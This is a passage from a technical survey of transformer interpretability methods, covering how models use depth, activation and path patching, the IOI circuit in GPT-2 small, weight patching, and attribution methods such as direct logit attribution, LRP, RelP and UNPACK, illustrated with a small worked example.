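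However, the removal results do not depend on angles, and later work supports the general pattern. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models that differ only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers. The deeper models had higher final variance in the residual stream, and their layers were less effective.

Controlling the variance may not solve the problem. Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input to each layer by the square root of the layer's number, and it improved training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found on three diagnostics that the method did not increase models' use of their depth, while starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training did. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found in experiments with up to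 512 layers that LayerNorm Scaling did worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN kept improving up to 256.

### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

Csordás and colleagues measured how much later layers depend on an earlier one by skipping the earlier layer, running the rest of the network and recording how much each later layer's update changed, relative to its original length. They took the largest change over all token positions and prompts, because a layer might matter only rarely.

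Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on the updates of the layers after it, but changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. When they skipped a second-half layer only at earlier positions, it had almost no effect at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the late layers mostly refine the prediction of the next token, each working largely independently of the others.

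If the model solved hard problems by building one step on another, it should use its later layers more on those problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later positions. They used 20 examples at each level of difficulty from two sets, one of maths problems and one of questions requiring several linked facts. The score did not rise with difficulty in either set. They also trained linear maps to predict the stream in Qwen 2.5 14B from that in the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) similarly finds that a model's loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors.

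Despite these results, transformers may be able to use depth for harder problems. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, the models used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolated the part of an update that exists only because several layers act together. Let g₁(h) and g₂(h) be the updates that two neighbouring layers compute from a stream h. Their joint component is:

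U = g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

U is the difference that the first layer's update makes to the second layer's update. If the second layer's update would be the same with or without the first layer's, U is 0. For three or more layers, Kim and Lim also subtract everything that any smaller group of those layers can account for.

Kim and Lim measured these components in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families at different stages of training. For three neighbouring layers in Pythia-6.9B, the joint component grew from 0.11 to 0.54 times the length of the last layer's update. In the smaller Pythia-410M, this cooperation became concentrated in the early part of the network. That fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that layers in the first half build on each other more than those in the second. But Kim and Lim studied only neighbouring layers, so they could have missed cooperation between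 distant ones.

### Why size does not measure importance

Kim and Lim also tested whether the size of a change determines its effect. They subtracted either the joint component or a random vector of the same length from the stream. They then compared the effects on perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint component multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing the random vector only doubled it. Removing the joint component raised perplexity more in all 35 combinations of model and group size, but the gap was sometimes small. In Amber-7B, for example, the factors for three layers were 1.8 and 1.05.

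A very large update can have no effect. In a model with layer normalisation before every block and before the unembedding, a layer could add 100 to every entry of the stream without changing any later calculation or any logit, because the normalisation subtracts the average. A small update can be decisive if a later layer or the unembedding is sensitive to its direction. For example, the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B make updates that are small relative to the stream but matter for the model's predictions.

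The size of an activation also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In the four-node example, we can replace b with max(0, 2a − 2) and change its weight into y from −4 to −2. This doubles b whenever it is active but leaves y the same for every input.

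## Measuring effects by replacing activations along nodes and edges

To find out whether a signal matters, a researcher can replace it and rerun the network. Activation patching gives one node, during a run on one input, the value it had on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. The procedure has four steps:

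1. Run the network on the original input and save every activation.
2. Do the same with the reference input.
3. Run the network again on one of the two inputs, but give one node its saved value from the other input. Recompute everything after that node.
4. Record how the output changes, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next node.

If we copy an MLP's output from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run and the logit of "Rome" rises relative to that of "Paris", that output carries information about the landmark. The change in the difference between the two logits is the node's total effect, which was 2 for node a in the four-node example.

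Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and token position, and moving on to single heads or neurons once the search has narrowed.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Patching can go in either direction. Denoising puts a value from the original run into the reference run to see whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a value from the reference run into the original run to see whether the behaviour breaks.

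Replacing activations in the two directions can identify different nodes in the same network. Suppose node C is a logic gate whose inputs, A and B, are both 1 on the original input and both 0 on the reference input.

| Patch | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising: set A to 1 in the reference run | C stays at 0 | C rises to 1 |
| Noising: set A to 0 in the original run | C falls to 0 | C stays at 1 |

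Restoring one input of an AND gate does not change its output while the other input is still 0, so denoising one input at a time misses both inputs, and only noising finds them. An OR gate needs only one input to be 1, so noising one input at a time misses both, and denoising finds them. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, transformers contain both patterns. A head that needs the output of an earlier head behaves like part of an AND gate, and two heads that do the same job behave like the inputs of an OR gate.

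Denoising a late node can also fail to reveal the earlier nodes it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds the two words, the head and the neuron, but denoising finds only the neuron, because its saved value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel".

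Neither direction shows how two nodes connect. If A and B both affect the output, A might act only through B, or it might act directly while B takes input from A and adjusts the result. Patching whole nodes can give the same scores in both cases, so a researcher has to patch one edge at a time to distinguish them.

### Patching a single edge

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this purpose. It measures how one attention head, the sender, affects the output through a chosen receiver. The receiver is either the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final residual stream. The method takes four runs:

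1. Run the model on the reference input and save every activation.
2. Run it on the original input and save every activation.
3. Run it on the original input with the sender at its reference value and all other heads frozen at their original values. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalisations, and record the value that the receiver would take.
4. Run it on the original input once more, changing only the receiver, which takes the recorded value. Recompute everything after the receiver and measure the logit difference.

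Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every route from sender to receiver through a third head, but not routes through MLPs. "Direct" in this method therefore means "not through another attention head", which is broader than the direct effect defined earlier. In the four-node example, if b were an attention head, step 3 would freeze it, and the direct effect of a on y would have a size of 6. If b were an MLP, step 3 would recompute it, and the procedure would give 2.

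In the strict version, only the chosen edge carries the new value. The table shows the results of starting from the reference run, x = 0, and sending the value a = 2 along one edge or both.

| Patched edge | Value of a that reaches b | b | Value of a that reaches y | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a → y | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| a → b | 2 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Patching the edge from a to y changes the output by 6, and patching the edge from a to b changes it by −4. Noising the same edges in the run on x = 2 changes the output by −6 and 4. The effects have the same size in both directions only because y adds its inputs, so neither edge's effect depends on the other.

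### Giving every path its own copy

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one edge to any set of paths. They rewrite the graph so that a node with several outgoing edges becomes several copies, one for each edge. They repeat this back to the input, until every path has an input copy of its own. For the four-node example, the rewritten network is:

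y(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 4 × max(0, x₂ − 1)

Here x₁ feeds the short path and x₂ feeds the path through b. With both copies at 2, the output is still 2. Setting one copy to 2 and the other to 0 gives the same path-specific effects as before, y(2, 0) = 6 and y(0, 2) = −4.

A researcher can use the rewritten graph to test a claim that only certain paths matter. The important paths receive the original input and all others receive the reference input. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the average size of the change the unexplained effect, and compare it with the change when no path receives the original input:

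proportion explained = 1 − unexplained effect / total effect

Suppose someone claims that only the short path matters at x = 2. Testing this claim changes the output from 2 to 6, so the unexplained effect is 4. The total effect is 2, so the proportion explained is 1 − 4/2, or −100 percent, which is worse than the score for claiming that no path matters.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this test to induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. For example, they make "athan" more likely after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer records at each token which token came before it, and an induction head uses these records to find what followed the current token last time. In a two-layer attention-only model, the paths in this account explained only 28.2 percent of the induction heads' effect. Adding paths through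 the other first-layer heads and from a few preceding tokens raised the figure to 55.2 percent.

The researchers looked for what was still missing by examining individual words where the patched model did better or worse than the original. One of the two induction heads also seemed to repeat earlier words whether or not the context matched. Including the paths for this behavior raised the proportion explained to 73.5 percent. The familiar account therefore described a real effect but was far from complete, even in a very small model.

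A list of paths can score highly without being complete. If five identical nodes decide the output by majority vote, any three of them fully explain it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of sufficiency.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their reference sentences kept the same structure but used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from 0.

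| Group | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Acts through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after the first "John" | First "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Second "John" | First "John" | Mainly values of the S-inhibition heads; keys for 0.10 |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" | Values of the S-inhibition heads; keys for 5.8 and 5.9 |
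| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final word | Second "John" | Queries of the name movers |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final word | "Mary" | Logits, in favour of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Final word | "Mary" | Logits, against "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Final word | Varies | Logits, mainly when the name movers are missing |

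Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first patching the direct route from each head to the logits at the final word. Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference, while patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered it. These last three heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check whether the three heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues simulated each one attending fully to a name. The name was then among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

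Wang and colleagues next asked why these heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They patched only the name movers' queries, reasoning that the values copy a name and that "Mary" occurs too early for its keys to contain much about the task. Four heads had a large effect through the queries. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These four are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

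The S-inhibition heads get their information from the second "John", so Wang and colleagues patched the inputs to their values at that position. They found two heads that attend back to the first "John" and two that attend to the word after it, as induction heads do. Patching the keys of the induction heads then identified the previous token heads. Earlier heads thus affect the induction heads through their keys, the S-inhibition heads mainly through their values, and the name movers through their queries.

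The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name itself or its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues tested these separately by patching in the heads' outputs from constructed sentences. The logit for "Mary" normally exceeded the logit for "John" by 3.55. This difference fell to 1.77 when they reversed the information about the name, to −0.99 when they reversed the position, and to −3.16 when they reversed both. The position therefore matters more, and reversing both puts "John" ahead by almost as much as "Mary" had been.

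If the model rejects whichever name occurs twice, as the circuit implies, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. Inserting a sentence about "John" instead lowered the share to 0.4 percent, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

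With every head outside the circuit set to its average activation, the logit difference was 87 percent of its original size. But Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference. Redundancy causes some of these differences. Removing all three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5 percent because other heads compensate. The circuit also includes the MLPs without explaining them, although the model can't do the task with all MLPs after the first layer removed.

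### What later work changed

Later work supports the main groups of heads. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used learned features instead of heads as nodes and found matching roles. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that activation patching identified the three name movers again in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, with one notable difference in the negative name movers. Wang and colleagues had guessed that these heads hedge the model's prediction to avoid large losses when it is wrong. In GPT-2 medium, the one active negative head attends only to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", which helps the model give the right answer. This head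 had the largest direct effect of any head.

Merullo and colleagues also used path patching on a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same as for IOI. The inhibition heads were active but gave no useful signal, and the model was right only 49.6 percent of the time. Adjusting four heads to work as they do in IOI raised accuracy to 93.7 percent. This is good evidence that the name movers perform a general copying step, which would make "name mover" too narrow a label.

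A more serious problem is that the circuit usually fails to reproduce the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) set everything outside the circuit to its average and compared the circuit's answers with GPT-2 small's. The two agreed on 99.5 percent of the sentences the model gets right, but on only 15.2 percent of those it gets wrong. An average logit difference can't reveal this because the model makes so few errors.

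Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads to add to the circuit, each at a particular token position. On 26,000 new sentences, 63 additions raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of comparable size did worse. In one error they traced, the missing heads changed the name movers' keys, a branch Wang and colleagues had set aside as unlikely to matter. The original circuit therefore describes well how the model usually succeeds but omits much of what causes its errors.

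Researchers still use path patching on larger models, often for tasks about which object is in which box. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes patching queries to test whether a sender changes where a head attends, and patching values to test whether it changes what the head moves. The resulting circuit was 89 percent accurate, compared with 100 percent for the full model and 34 percent for random heads. The circuits can be large. For CodeLlama-13B, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) lists 106 heads for sentences that describe a box's contents and 118 for sentences that put something into a box.

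### Replacing weights to find where a behaviour originates

A node that matters under activation patching may only be relaying a signal from elsewhere. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find the signal's origin by replacing a node's parameters instead of its activation. Their method needs a base model and a version with the same architecture that gained a new ability through further training. They copy one node's weights from the trained model into the base model, run the result on the same input, and check whether the ability appears.

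The four-node example shows how patching activations differs from copying parameters. Suppose a is always 0 in a base version, and training changed only this node, to a = x. At x = 2, the base version outputs 0. Copying the activation b = 1 from the trained version changes the output to −4, so activation patching measures an effect for b. Copying b's parameters changes nothing, because training didn't change them. Copying a's parameters gives an output of 2, the same as in the trained version.

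Sun and colleagues studied instruction following in three pairs of Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. A single next-token logit can't show whether a model is following an instruction throughout a long answer, so they used an internal measure. They averaged the difference in the trained model's residual stream between prompts with and without the instruction, which gives a direction v. Let F be the similarity between a model's residual stream and v. The score of a node is:

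(F of the patched base model − F of the base model) / (F of the trained model − F of the base model)

A score of 1 means the node's weights alone restore the whole difference. The tests covered six instructions from the IFEval benchmark, such as avoiding commas or adding a title. Sun and colleagues left out the benchmark's other tasks because the directions for those tasks were too weak to be reliable.

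For the instruction to write in capital letters, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching tended to pick out neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them to the base model brought little of it back. Removing the neurons also damaged the behaviour, and restoring them brought back much more of it. This fits the idea that the neurons create the signal and the heads gather and route it.

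Sun and colleagues also traced the heads' inputs back to earlier neurons. On average, weight patching had also selected about a third of the neurons they reached. The two selections are not fully independent, because both depend on how much training changed a neuron's weights. Better evidence for weight patching is that transplanting its top 5 percent of nodes into the base model restored more instruction following than transplanting the top 5 percent chosen by activation patching.

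Sun and colleagues tested the scores in practice by using them to decide how to combine models specialised in code, mathematics and instruction following. Their method had the best average result for three of four combinations. Much of its advantage came from IFEval, which had also supplied the instructions for the localisation tests.

Weight patching can locate only the differences between two models, so it cannot find the source of an ability that both have. Like denoising, it can also miss nodes that have an effect only in combination. Sun and colleagues saw signs of this in the early neurons, where removing a small group could suddenly destroy the behaviour even though no single neuron accounted for that behaviour.

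### The cost in forward passes

Activation patching needs one run per node, plus the two saved runs. Testing every head in GPT-2 small takes 146 runs for each pair of sentences, or more if the researcher patches each token position separately.

There are far more edges than nodes. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair has three branches, giving 28,512 edges. The third step of path patching can record all receivers of a sender at once, but the fourth needs a separate run for each edge. Testing every edge on 200 pairs of sentences would take about 5.7 million runs. Wang and colleagues avoided this by working backwards and testing only edges into heads they had already found, though this search can miss a branch that nobody thinks to test.

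Patching single neurons is also slow. Sun and colleagues needed about 20 days on three graphics cards to patch the weights of the neurons in the 13-billion-parameter model. A gradient estimate took 28 seconds, but only 49 percent of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from exact patching.

### States that no real input produces

Patching, like setting nodes to their means, can combine activations that never occur together. In the four-node example, the edge patch that gives an output of 6 combines a = 2 with b = 0, although b is always 1 when a is 2. This is harmless in that network, but suppose it also had a node d = max(0, a − 2b − 1), with a weight of 5 into y. For every real input, d is 0 and doesn't affect the output. The patch would make d equal to 1, which would raise the output from 6 to 11.

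*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention create combinations of activations that do not occur naturally in the network. This divergence is harmless if it does not affect later nodes, but "pernicious" if it produces the expected behaviour through a pathway the network does not naturally use.

Careful patching may reduce the problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model completes with a number 88.1 percent of the time. Adding noise to the input of one head, 5.6, lowered the rate to 82.5 percent, while using the head's activation for a different number left it at 88.0 percent. The second patch changed which number the head received but preserved the information that it was a number. Still, a value that is natural for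 one node may not fit with the values around it.

Another reply is to detect suspicious patches. *reward-lens* flags an activation that lies too far from its usual distribution, and treats it as pernicious if the patch also has a large effect. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance is a useful warning. They planted hidden pathways like d in four language models, so they knew which patches had succeeded through the wrong route. On a task about "he" and "she", two common distance measures identified those patches worse than chance in all four models. The measure *reward-lens* uses gave inconsistent results.

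Liu and Chen had more success looking at what happens after the patch. They forced each later neuron to stay within the range it has on real inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but was unreliable when only the combination of activations was unnatural.

Researchers still disagree about how often ordinary models contain such pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 percent of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range, though their check could have missed unnatural combinations. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30 percent on a grammar task for one method, which excludes the directions most likely to carry the real signal and then searches for another to patch. That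 search is much more likely to find an unnatural route than copying a head's activation from a similar sentence is.

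## Splitting an output into additive parts and passing credit backwards

Patching requires a new run of the network for every node or edge. It takes less computation to run the network once and divide its output among the nodes by arithmetic. In a transformer, this division starts from the residual stream, which is already a sum of the nodes' outputs.

### Direct logit attribution

Let X be the final stream at the position where the model predicts the next token, and let cₖ be the part of X that node k wrote. In the final layer normalisation, let σ be the standard deviation and w the learned scale. If we freeze σ at its value for this run, every step from the stream to the logits is linear, so a token's logit has one term for each node:

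contribution of node k = [w × (cₖ − average entry of cₖ) / σ] · u

Here u is the token's column of the unembedding matrix, and the dot stands for a dot product. The terms add up to the logit, apart from a constant from biases. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution.

To explain a logit difference, we replace u with the right token's column minus the wrong token's. When there is no particular wrong token to compare against, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) subtracts the average column of the whole vocabulary instead. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, so a node's effect on one logit matters only relative to its effect on the others.

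Freezing σ leaves out how removing a head would change σ. For example, removing a head might reduce σ from 2 to 1.5, which would increase every other contribution to the logit by a third.

More seriously, direct logit attribution misses every effect a node has through later nodes. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads get little credit because they act on the queries of the name movers. A node at an earlier token position gets no credit, because only the stream at the final position reaches the logits. Such nodes often matter. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a method that does include effects through later nodes. More than half of the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position.

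Ranking nodes one at a time can also lead to circuits that are far too large, as van Breda and Acar found in *Explaining the Explainer* (2026). They studied a transformer that reads numerical data and writes an equation to fit them. Their "direct logit attribution" differs from the measurement above, because they patch out one head or MLP and record how much the logit changes. They then patched out every component and restored them in order, starting with the highest-scoring. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model could write the sine function again only after nearly all of them were restored. An evolutionary search, which tests whole sets of components together, found a working circuit of 57 components.

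Their scores already include effects through later nodes, so omitting those effects cannot be the problem. A likely explanation is that many components are useful only in combination, which individual scores cannot show. The result comes from one model with a vocabulary of about 20 tokens, and even the circuits from the evolutionary search contained 40 to 78 percent of the model's components.

### Freezing gates and attention patterns

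To give credit to earlier nodes, we have to split the later nodes' outputs as well. A ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, and this multiplier is called its gate. Smoother activation functions have gates too, equal to the output divided by the input. If we freeze the gate at its value for the current run, the neuron becomes a linear function of its inputs.

Freezing an attention pattern also makes a head linear, because its output becomes a fixed weighted sum of value vectors. If we freeze every normalisation as well, the whole network is linear, and we can pass credit back layer by layer to the embeddings.

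In the four-node example at x = 2, b's gate is 1, so b = a − 1 and

y = 3a − 4(a − 1) = 3a − 4a + 4 = 6 − 8 + 4 = 2

Node a contributes 6 directly and −8 through b, and b's bias contributes +4. Working backwards gives the same result. Node b has a credit of −4, which is split in proportion to the two parts of b's value, 2 from a and −1 from the bias. These sum to 1, so node a gets 2/1 × −4 = −8 and the bias gets −1/1 × −4 = +4.

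The net credit of a is 6 − 8 = −2, although its total effect is +2. The two differ because freezing holds the gate open, so no node gets credit for opening it. At x = 0 the gate is closed and the bias has no effect on the output, so the bias contributes 4 at x = 2 only because a opens the gate. Similarly, freezing the attention pattern gives the S-inhibition heads no credit for making the name movers attend to "Mary".

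### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of rules for passing credit, called relevance (R), backwards. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to find which pixels an image classifier relied on. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to score attention heads. The guiding principle is conservation, which means that the total relevance in each layer should equal the total in the layer after it. If every layer conserves relevance, the scores satisfy completeness.

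For a linear layer with outputs zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ, the basic rule is the ε-rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢxᵢ × Rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)

Each input gets relevance in proportion to what it added to the output. The small number ε has the same sign as zⱼ and prevents division by zero. With ε = 0, this is the rule that gave −8 and +4 above. The shares can be much larger than the amount they divide. At x = 1.01, for example, b contributes only −0.04 to the output, but this splits into −4.04 for a and +4 for the bias.

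The bias's share never reaches the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) follows Bach and colleagues in treating a bias as an extra node that keeps its share, so the total is still conserved. The paper also describes dividing this share equally among the layer's inputs. In the four-node example, b's only input is a, so a would get −8 + 4 = −4 through b, and a's net credit would be 2 instead of −2.

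Transformers also need rules for multiplication, softmax and normalisation. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed a version now called CP-LRP, which freezes the attention pattern and sends all of a head's relevance to its values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations did not pass relevance through the MLPs.

AttnLRP also sends relevance through the attention pattern. Suppose one entry of a head's output is o = Σₛ αₛvₛ, where αₛ is the attention weight on position s and vₛ is the value there. Each product αₛvₛ gets its proportional share of the relevance, and each of its two factors gets half of that share:

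R(αₛ) = R(vₛ) = αₛvₛ / (2o + ε) × R(o)

An attention weight affects every entry of the head's output, so its relevance is the sum over those entries. The weights then pass their relevance to the scores qₛ that went into the softmax:

R(qₛ) = qₛ × (R(αₛ) − αₛ × Σₜ R(αₜ))

The softmax rule does not pass on all the relevance. Suppose two positions have scores of 2 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to a hidden bias term. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a softmax with all its scores at 0 still produces equal positive weights, much as a layer with a bias produces an output from zero input.

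An ordinary linear approximation of normalisation would assign almost all the relevance to the bias term, because multiplying the whole stream by a constant barely changes the normalised result. Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the divisor as a constant, and Achtibat and colleagues derived the same rule by expanding around zero.

| Operation | Rule | What happens to the total |
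|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Divide in proportion to weight × input | Conserved if the bias's share counts |
| Activation function | Pass everything to its one input | Conserved |
| Normalisation | Freeze the divisor | Conserved |
| Attention weights × values, CP-LRP | Give everything to the values | Conserved, but queries and keys get nothing |
| Attention weights × values, AttnLRP | Give half to the weights and half to the values | Conserved |
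| Softmax, AttnLRP | Use the formula above | A hidden bias term absorbs part |

Achtibat and colleagues tested the scores on questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text. With AttnLRP, the highest-scoring token was inside the right answer for 96 percent of the questions that Mixtral 8x7B answered correctly, compared with 50 percent for CP-LRP. For Flan-T5-XL, a model with fewer nonlinear parts, the figures were 94 percent for AttnLRP and 91 percent for CP-LRP. The test assumes that the model relied only on the words of the answer, which is not always true.

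When a method splits an output into parts that add up to it, the parts are only as meaningful as the output itself. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-2's raw logits are often around −100, an offset that has no effect on its probabilities. When they applied AttnLRP to the raw logit, it passed their test on only 6 percent of sentences, because it was mostly attributing the offset. Subtracting the average logit raised the pass rate to 99 percent.

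### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used LRP to estimate the results of activation patching. A common shortcut multiplies the change in a node's activation by the gradient of the output. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP, which is the node's relevance per unit of activation:

RelP score of node n = (n on the reference input − n on the original input) · ρ

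The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many nodes there are. Researchers compute ρ with ordinary backpropagation, treating the frozen quantities as constants. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze the gates of activation functions and the divisors of normalisations, and used the half-and-half rule in models whose MLPs multiply two signals. They used no special rule for attention.

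They compared the scores with real activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI sentences in which the two names swap roles. The table shows the correlation for the ordinary gradient, then for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
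| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |

RelP did better in almost every case across the eight models tested, and its advantage was usually greatest for MLPs. But agreement was much weaker in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so the near-perfect figures for GPT-2 may not hold for larger models.

RelP still cannot account for a gate that opens or closes. In the four-node example at x = 2, the coefficient for a is 3 − 4 = −1. Replacing a = 2 with its reference value of 0 therefore gets a score of (0 − 2) × (−1) = +2, but the output falls by 2.

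RelP is less convenient than an ordinary gradient because someone has to choose suitable rules for each type of model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces this work by passing relevance back through the graph that standard software already records for computing gradients. The rules can also differ between versions of RelP. The version Arora and colleagues use blocks all credit through queries and keys, which the original allowed.

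### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes, published in 2024, measure how much of a sum each part accounts for by size. In the formula that Chen and colleagues give for the method, a part z of a total y gets the score

max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score is high when the part is close to the total, and it can never be negative. In the four-node example, the total is 2. Node a's direct part of 6 gets 0, because 2 − |6 − 2| is −2. Node b's part of −4 also gets 0, because 2 − |−4 − 2| is −4. The scores therefore hide the fact that a raised the output directly and b lowered it. They are also the same whichever token we want to explain, so they can't show that a word favours "Mary" over "John".

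### UNPACK

Chen and colleagues developed UNPACK to get signed scores for nodes, edges, paths and input tokens from one backward calculation. It needs a single forward pass and no gradients. It relies on the residual stream being a sum, and on attention heads and MLPs sharing what they call a key-value form:

output = Σᵢ φ(S)ᵢUᵢ

Each entry i has a value Uᵢ and a score Sᵢ, and the function φ turns the scores into the weights on the values.

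| | Attention head | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | Earlier token positions and the current one | Neurons |
| Scores S | Match between query and key | Neurons' totals before the activation function |
| Function φ | Softmax | Activation function |
| Values U | Value vectors | Fixed vectors that the neurons write to the stream |

UNPACK starts with direct logit attribution, which gives each node that wrote to the final stream a credit I. It then divides that credit in two stages. In stage 1, the node's entries share the credit according to how far each one pushed the output in a direction d:

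Iᵢ = I × φ(S)ᵢ(Uᵢ · d) / D

At the start, d is the direction that raises the target logit. Further back, d is the actual output of the attention block or MLP. D is the sum of φ(S)ᵢ(Uᵢ · d) over all entries, with a safeguard described below.

Using d avoids a known problem with attention weights, which is that many heads attend strongly to the first token of a text even though its value adds almost nothing to their output. When Chen and colleagues divided credit by attention weight alone, the first token got the most credit in 32 percent of IOI sentences. When they included d, it never did.

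In stage 2, each entry passes its credit to the earlier nodes that built it. For an MLP, these are the nodes that contributed to the neuron's total, since the values are fixed weights. For an attention head, the credit splits equally into three branches:

- The key branch goes to nodes that wrote the key at the attended position.
- The query branch goes to nodes that wrote the query at the current position.
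- The value branch goes to nodes that wrote the value at the attended position.

Within each branch, nodes share the credit in proportion to what they contributed. Both stages then repeat for each of these nodes, moving to an earlier layer each time, until all the credit reaches the embeddings. Unlike CP-LRP, UNPACK can therefore credit an S-inhibition head for changing a name mover's query. It also ignores biases, so in the four-node example b would pass its whole −4 to a, and a's net credit would be 2.

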